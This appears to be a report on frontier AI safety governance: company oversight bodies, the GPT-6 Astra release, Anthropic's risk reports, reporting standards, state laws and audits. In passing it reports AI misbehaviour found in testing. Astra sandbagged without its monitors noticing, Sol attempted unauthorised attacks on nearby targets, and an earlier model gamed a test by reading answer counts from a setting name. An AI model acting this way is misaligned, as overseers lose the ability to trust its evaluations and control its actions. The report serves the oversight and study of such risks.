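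The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees this process. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could demand more safeguards or halt a release.

Google described its arrangements more loosely in the February 2025 version of its framework. It named three internal councils, two of them at Google DeepMind, that might approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. A model past a full threshold could go on general release only after the appropriate body accepted the written case for its safety. Google didn't say which council would handle which decision, or what would happen if they disagreed.

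The Trust is the most unusual of these bodies. Anthropic (2026) described its members as independent of management and investors, with no shares in the company, when Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, was appointed in July. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in 2023, the Trust gains the right to choose a majority of the board. Since Anthropic changed its policy on 29 April 2026, the Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings. It can also address the public, and it wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026).

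In this table, a dash marks a power that the rules described above don't mention.

| Body | Advise | Delay a release | Veto a release | Appoint outside reviewers | Speak publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | Only by persuading the chief executive | No | Can draw on outside experts | – |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Yes | Shares the final decision with the chief executive | – | – |
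| Anthropic's board | Yes | If the case relies on rivals' risks | If the case relies on rivals' risks | Anthropic consults it | – |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | If the case relies on rivals' risks | If the case relies on rivals' risks | Approves them, and can request a review | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a model past a threshold | – | – |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, except for confidential details |

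On paper, OpenAI's committee has the strongest power to stop a release, and Anthropic's Trust has the most power to have outsiders check one. Anthropic's board can presumably also overrule or replace the chief executive, as most boards can, but directors who receive a report after the decision may be reluctant to take such a drastic step.

### GPT-6 Astra, from suspicion to release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical cyber level. The company reached that judgement in stages and released the model two days after announcing it.

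| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Judgement | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | A few days of internal tests, and experts' assessments | OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level | Internal work with Astra stops wherever it doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 1 September | New software flaws that Astra found and exploited, and a perfect score on a test of known ones | Astra meets the Critical level, and its safeguards are sufficient | Some small experimental training runs remain on hold |
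| 3 September | Further tests of safeguards and behaviour | OpenAI releases Astra | A small group of testers gets the most advanced cyber abilities first |

OpenAI had limited evidence when it concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it said so the next day. It isolated the places where staff tested Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored everything it did as an agent. It also promised to involve government agencies and AI safety organisations in the testing.

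By September OpenAI had much better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of whether a model can exploit known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data. So staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Google's V8 browser software, all disclosed between June and August. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

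This is strong evidence for most of the first condition in OpenAI's threshold. It is weakest on the requirement of "many", because OpenAI described expert-led attacks on only one browser and one operating system. Still, a company would be foolish to wait for many successful attacks before strengthening its safeguards. The British tests published later, in December, supported the rating.

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI had not decided whether Astra was Critical, so it let work continue only where the new security rules were in place. In September it announced that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI therefore never said publicly that it had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, the situation the halt was meant for.

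That doesn't mean OpenAI evaded the rule, since it had spent several weeks improving the safeguards. But a company that chooses when to make its finding can wait until the safeguards are ready, so that the halt never applies. OpenAI could prevent this by requiring itself to treat a model as Critical from the day it can no longer rule that level out, instead of doing so only as an occasional precaution.

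The training pause after the Hugging Face incident also contributed to Astra's delay. OpenAI held back the main run for future versions until 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra attacking something without permission. For misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. But if eight attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time. OpenAI therefore also uses filters, stricter refusals for high-risk accounts and monitoring across several conversations. It planned to give the advanced cyber abilities to a few testers first, then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

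To test for unauthorised attacks, OpenAI gave both models the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets nearby. With its safeguards off, Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also reported at release that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. These results are encouraging, but the first test checks only for a failure OpenAI already knew about.

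OpenAI also disclosed that when testers told Astra to underperform in a test, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. This makes the good results on behaviour less reassuring, since they depend partly on monitors detecting problems, but it doesn't weaken the Critical finding.

OpenAI's three announcements contain a useful amount of evidence but don't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, so readers can't tell whether anyone advised against the release. The August announcement gave outsiders nearly four weeks' notice that Astra might be dangerous, but they had only two days to question OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were sufficient.

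### How Anthropic argues that its risk is low

Anthropic's risk reports began with a pilot. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the danger from models acting against people's wishes. They published it with two reviews, one by two colleagues and the other by METR. The first full report followed in February 2026, and the second, 186 pages long, on 14 August.

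The Anthropic report from August deals with misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its section on misaligned models contains the eight numbered claims mentioned earlier. To connect them, the authors divide misalignment into three kinds: what they already know about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The total risk R is then

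R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃,

where p is the probability that each kind exists, h is the harm it would be expected to cause without safeguards, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

Anthropic then argues that at least one factor in each product is small. For example, it thinks that known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have shown up in tests. The claims aren't independent, however. Anthropic acknowledges that if models are better at hiding their behaviour than it believes, several of the other claims fail too.

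In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its inputs. He is right, at least for now. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low" but has no strict definition separating that from "very low" or "medium".

Numerical estimates don't necessarily settle how to describe a risk. For new biological weapons, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group would try to make one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that a successful group's weapon would be used. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Ten such groups would produce Anthropic's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so choosing a single word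 to describe it depends heavily on judgement.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz would have chosen "medium", and points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" in its eighth claim. The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one source, so "very low" would make sense only if it excluded deliberately engineered misalignment.

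Before publication, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this took 24 minutes. The review described the section as candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident that the company could have described in general terms.

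Anthropic published the model's review and called its criticisms fair. A model can't independently judge whether models like it are safe, but this one had seen internal records that most outside reviewers never see. Readers learned from its review that the hidden incident was important.

Anthropic allows itself to redact a report mainly to obey the law, protect trade secrets or public safety, or preserve somebody's privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists. For an April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic showed the redacted passages to an internal "Stress-Testing Team" and other technical employees, and asked reviewers whether the redactions were justified. Since July the company has had to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Previously all staff with regular clearance could read it.

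Even a reader with a report's full text can't check a risk that the company didn't know about. The August report disclosed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had not covered about 50,000 contractors for eleven months, during which they had some 133 million exchanges with its models. An automated search flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 without such an explanation, along with a sample of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap already existed when Anthropic published its February report, which didn't consider those contractors. Anthropic has since raised that report's rating for biological risk from "very low" to "low".

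The review before employees start using a new model is much shorter. For an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2, it consisted mainly of discussions among key staff, using results largely from earlier versions. As a precaution, Anthropic first let staff use Model 2 only in places with better controls. Mowshowitz suggests that the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use. That seems right for a model the company never plans to sell, because no later release will prompt a fuller review.

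### Reviewers who work for the company

The main objection to these arrangements is that most reviewers work for the company that wants to release the model. If a rival is about to release something better, an employee who asks for another month of tests is asking colleagues to lose money. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Anthropic cannot be objective in concluding that the benefits of its work outweigh the risks.

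This can distort even honest reviewers' work, as an example from February shows. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. A key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the most reassuring answer available was a probability below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

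Five of the 16 employees gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic questioned those five again and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one had never said so directly. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. But if a company rechecks only the worrying answers, it will correct those that were too worrying and miss those that were too reassuring.

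One reply to the objection is that companies are legally liable for what they do. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and European fines can be much larger. OpenAI's governance framework lists the subsidiaries responsible for complying with each law. A company that sells shares can also be sued by investors it has misled. Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. This is consistent with legal duties making companies more candid, though Anthropic may have had other reasons to disclose it.

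Liability works less well for the worst harms. A fine of $1 million means little to a company that spends billions on computing, and no company can pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. Lawsuits also come after the harm, too late for an employee's warning to help prevent it.

Employees can also report a bad decision. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and gives its board quarterly updates. At least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. In February 2026 the company added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

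These are good rules, but there is little public evidence of how well they work. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the number of complaints or what it did about them. The Hugging Face incident also showed that harm can occur even when staff notice a problem months in advance.

The evidence is strongest for outside review. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the evidence in the February report was inadequate to establish this. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. It also objected that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully replacing researchers. As a result of the review, Anthropic was expected to correct its description of the survey.

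The review also had limits. METR looked at only one section, so it could not have found the gap in the biological filters. The review began on 6 March and finished on 27 April, long after customers had started using the model. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing from METR's text. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact sensitive details but not block a review.

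Anthropic's current policy is better on several of these points. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish anything that isn't confidential. But they receive the report only around the time the board does, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. They then have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can embarrass Anthropic or improve its next report, but it will usually come too late to affect the decision.

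The conditions for a compulsory outside review also depend on judgement. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the automated-research threshold, and the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions hide too much. The Trust can also request a review in any other case. It had not done so when the August report came out, though METR examined one section of that report.

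The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. Because Anthropic announced in November that it had met the automated-research threshold, a heavily redacted report should now require an outside review. Anthropic says it will try to have such reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. It should have them finished before the executives decide, at least for its most capable models. Until it does, the Trust could request a review of every section, including those on biological weapons, where the worst known gap went unnoticed for eleven months.

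## Publishing results and auditing the programme

Most outsiders first learn about a company's tests from its system card, which the company writes itself and usually publishes when it releases the model. By then they can't influence the release, but if the card is detailed enough, they can judge whether the company had good reasons for it.

### What a reader needs to know

Suppose the company that makes the sick-note chatbot announces that its new version is safe because it scored only 30% on a forgery test. To check this claim, a reader needs to know:

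- Threat model: whether the company is worried about one pupil who wants a day off or about somebody selling notes to the whole school.
- Test content: what kinds of note the chatbot had to write, ideally with an example.
- Elicitation: whether the testers switched off the chatbot's refusals and gave it a real letter to copy.
- Human comparison: how often pupils fool the secretary by themselves, and how hard those pupils tried.
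- Alarming score: which result would have stopped the release, and when the company chose it.
- Uncertainty: how many notes the score is based on. With 50 notes the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and with 500 it is about 4.
- Tester: who ran the test, and who paid them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues in August 2025, turned most of these questions into a reporting standard for chemical and biological question sets. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society before publishing it. STREAM has 28 criteria, of which 23 apply to a typical test with written answers and a human comparison. A developer gets one point for meeting a criterion fully, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing otherwise. For uncertainty, for example, a developer meets the minimum by reporting a margin of error and gets full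 credit by also reporting the number of runs.

STREAM requires all the information to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for details that readers would have to find in an older paper. It measures only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a very poor test. This is reasonable, because readers could then see the test's flaws. A more serious weakness is that STREAM covers who wrote the questions and who marked the answers, but has no criterion for who ran the test.

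### One test in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers four tests that OpenAI used to judge whether Astra had reached its High biological level. In one, TroubleshootingBench, the model has to find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures that scientists wrote from their own experience. The table compares STREAM's six categories with OpenAI's summary of this test and its general remarks on the biology tests.

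| STREAM category | What OpenAI reports | What is not in this test's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The concern is novices making known threats, who lack practical laboratory skills; the threshold is 36.4% | A sample question and answer; when OpenAI set the threshold; what a low score would prove |
| Test construction and marking (9) | 156 short-answer questions; scientists with PhDs wrote them and other experts reviewed them | Who or what marked the answers, and how reliably |
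| Elicitation (3) | Astra's trained refusals were active; OpenAI varied prompts and tools "where relevant" | The exact version of Astra; the prompts, tools and limits for this test |
| Model performance (3) | 48.44%, or 63.46% if refusals count as correct answers | A margin of error; the number of runs |
| Human baseline (5) | 12 experts with PhDs; the 80th percentile was 36.4% | How OpenAI recruited them; their average score; the time and tools they had |
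| Interpretation (5) | OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution; laboratory studies with people might change that | Forecasts, time for review and disagreements, which a developer may cover once for the whole card |

The most important omission is how OpenAI marked the answers. Astra's score of 48.44% on the 156 questions can't be a simple count of correct answers from one run, because 75 correct answers would give 48.08% and 76 would give 48.72%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or given part marks, but readers can't tell which.

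OpenAI handles refusals well. On another of the four tests, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions, it published Astra's score of 63%, below the 80% threshold, and also the score of 90% that Astra would get if refusals and incomplete answers counted as successes.

Testers adjust for refusals in different ways. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves out the questions a model refuses. By that method, Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench would be about 57%. Readers could see 48%, 57% or 63% for the same answers, depending on who wrote the report.

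The missing margin of error also matters. If all 156 questions were independent, the 95% margin would be roughly

1.96 × √(0.4844 × 0.5156 / 156) = 0.078,

or 8 percentage points, which puts Astra clearly above the threshold. But OpenAI based three questions on each of 52 procedures. If Astra always got all three right or all three wrong, there would in effect be only 52 questions. The margin would then be 14 points, and the score would no longer be clearly above 36.4%. The threshold is uncertain too, since the 80th percentile of 12 people depends on roughly the third-best score.

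None of this undermines OpenAI's decision, because the company treated Astra as High anyway. Readers need the details more when a result is reassuring. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four tests for the Critical biological level, so OpenAI did not apply stricter safeguards. Three of these tests are new, and OpenAI acknowledges that their thresholds were difficult to set and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If those thresholds are too high, the company has underestimated the danger.

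OpenAI also explains that it retired an older test because early versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a setting in the test software. Few readers could have discovered this themselves. The card's change log lists six changes in September 2026, including corrected scores on a health test. Without the log, returning readers might not realise that a figure had changed.

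### Reporting a sensitive or classified finding

Some details that readers need would also help an attacker. The simplest solution is for the company to redact the dangerous parts of its report before publishing it. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a redacted biology question. The reader can't see the organism or the procedure, but can see what kind of answer the question calls for, how long the hidden passages are and that the question is about average in difficulty.

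Readers of a redacted report have to trust that the company removed only dangerous information, and nothing that was merely embarrassing. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, makes improper redaction riskier for companies. A company that redacts a document the law requires must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the redacted information for five years, so an investigator could check it later.

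A company can also give a fuller version of its results to a trusted reviewer, who then publishes a statement about it. Under STREAM, a company loses no marks for leaving out sensitive details if an independent body confirms having seen them. Readers must then trust that the reviewer is competent and independent, and that the company handed over everything relevant. The reviewer can reduce doubts about missing material by listing what the company refused to provide.

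When a test is classified, the public may get only a conclusion from a named body, such as that a model doesn't meet the threshold. They then have to trust the whole process, including the choice of questions, the elicitation, the marking and the officials' freedom to announce bad news.

An agency that publishes a conclusion without the evidence behind it could often safely include the dates of the test, the version of the model, whether safeguards were on, how many experts took part and whether any of them disagreed. Readers still couldn't check the conclusion, but they would know whether it was based on an afternoon's work by two experts or a month's work by twenty.

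An agency should also decide before testing whether to publish a conclusion for every model or for none. If it announces that nine models are below the threshold and says nothing about a tenth, people will guess the tenth result. An agency that publishes no conclusions can still confirm that it tested each model, as the American civilian centre could do now that it seems to have stopped publishing model evaluations.

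### How much the companies' frameworks promise

A system card covers one model. Readers also need the company's safety framework, which sets out what the company has promised to do with the results. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI published scores for the frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

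Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
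| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company that adopted its rivals' best written commitments would score three times the median, which is more informative than how the companies rank. The gap between that achievable score and the median is widest in governance, even though companies can borrow well-tested arrangements from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and most didn't mention a senior executive responsible for risk.

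All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers outside their existing categories. The second weakness is worrying because a company can pass every test it chose and still miss a danger its staff never thought of.

The percentages need some caution. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal that also involved SaferAI staff, so the group was judging companies against its own idea of good practice. The group also scored written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

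Some of the frameworks have changed since the study. Anthropic no longer makes release conditional on adequate safeguards, which should lower its score, because the criteria include a commitment to pause when safeguards fall short. But it now lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews, which should raise its score for governance. Google published a new version of its framework in April 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August. Stelling and colleagues had already complained that companies sometimes weakened commitments without explaining why, and recommended change logs like the one in OpenAI's system card.

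### What the state laws require

Vague promises matter more now that some are legally binding. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

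A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't clear what would count as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that promises to test every model for four weeks breaks the law if it stops after three, but it probably wouldn't if it had promised only "appropriate" testing. California therefore needs some way of judging whether a framework is good enough, as well as whether the company followed it.

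SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. The framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess risks, and the summaries must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar revenue limit and also requires published frameworks. The Paypers, a news site about payments, reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for developers. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to a July 2026 analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

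| Measure | Starts | Reporting | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments; critical safety incidents within 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Framework; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to New York's | Every year from 2028 |
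| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | A timeline for safety controls by 31 December 2026 | Companies hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

State law will therefore not require audits until 2028, and a developer can release several generations of models before then.

### The White House accord

President Trump and leading technology companies signed an accord on frontier AI safety on 29 September 2026. It has four layers, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026): safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord should bring auditors in sooner, but with less force, because "morally binding" means that no court can enforce it.

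The original accord had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed deadlines with the administration in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold an independent board committee meeting to review compliance.

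The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the standards are due. Each company also writes its own standards, so two auditors could both report full compliance at companies with very different protections. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and receiving the report in 2028.

The auditors' task may also be too narrow. They will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This is useful for assessing an agent that breaks out of a test, but it is a poor way to find dangerous capabilities, because a model that answers a terrorist's chemistry questions may be working as intended.

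The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm might help design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its review. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business relationships and independent checks on their work. These loopholes are real, although Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would probably benefit from rules that favour established firms.

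Finding auditors with the right skills is also difficult. An accountant may know how to trace a decision through a company's records but not how to recognise poor elicitation, and a red teamer may have the opposite problem. Desai is right that an audit needs both skills, so most companies will probably have to hire a team or more than one firm.

### Testing a model and auditing a programme

Model tests measure what a model can do, while an audit of the programme checks whether the company chose sensible tests, ran them properly and acted on the results. Tests and audits can produce opposite results. No model test could have revealed that contractors were outside Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, but an auditor might have found this quickly by comparing the list of users with the list of filtered accounts.

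An auditor could start with a single score in a system card and trace it through the company:

1. Ask for the original records of the test, and check that they produce the published score.
2. Check that the company tested the version it released, or one at least as capable.
3. Compare the date on which staff set the threshold with the date of the first result.
4. Find out whether the people who approved the release had read the internal criticism beforehand.
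5. Check that the promised safeguards covered everyone with access, including employees and contractors.
6. Ask which tests the company ran but left out of the card.

Only the last step starts from something readers can't see, so a company that ran ten tests and published only the six most reassuring results could easily pass the other five steps.

A bad programme can also pass an audit. If a company promises to ask its model ten easy questions, asks them and records the answers accurately, an auditor who checks only for compliance will find nothing wrong. Auditors therefore need permission to criticise the tests themselves. They should also repeat a few of the tests, since even perfect records can't show that the testers tried hard enough.

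### Auditors without clearances

An auditor without a clearance can still check that a classified test took place, that the government received the right version of the model and that the company followed any unclassified advice it got back. In the nuclear case, for example, the auditor could confirm that Anthropic's engineers had used NNSA's list of warning signs to build their classifier.

The auditor couldn't check whether the classified questions were relevant, whether the experts marked the answers correctly or whether the threshold made sense. The government's cyber benchmark is even harder to audit, because a developer may never learn its own model's result. In that case, the developer couldn't show the result to an auditor, and nobody could fault it for failing to act on it.

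Hiring only cleared auditors wouldn't solve this, because they normally couldn't publish their reasons. Dividing the work would be better. A cleared assessor, such as one of the federal research centres that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed for the cyber tests, could examine the classified part and give the company's auditor an unclassified statement about whether the method was sound. The public would have to trust the assessor, but would no longer rely solely on the agency that designed the test.

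Until such an arrangement exists, auditors of AI companies can borrow a practice from accounting. When financial auditors can't examine an important part of a company's accounts, they issue a "qualified" opinion, which approves the rest and names the exception. An AI auditor could likewise approve a programme except for its nuclear and classified cyber tests, so that readers know which of the company's claims the auditor couldn't check.
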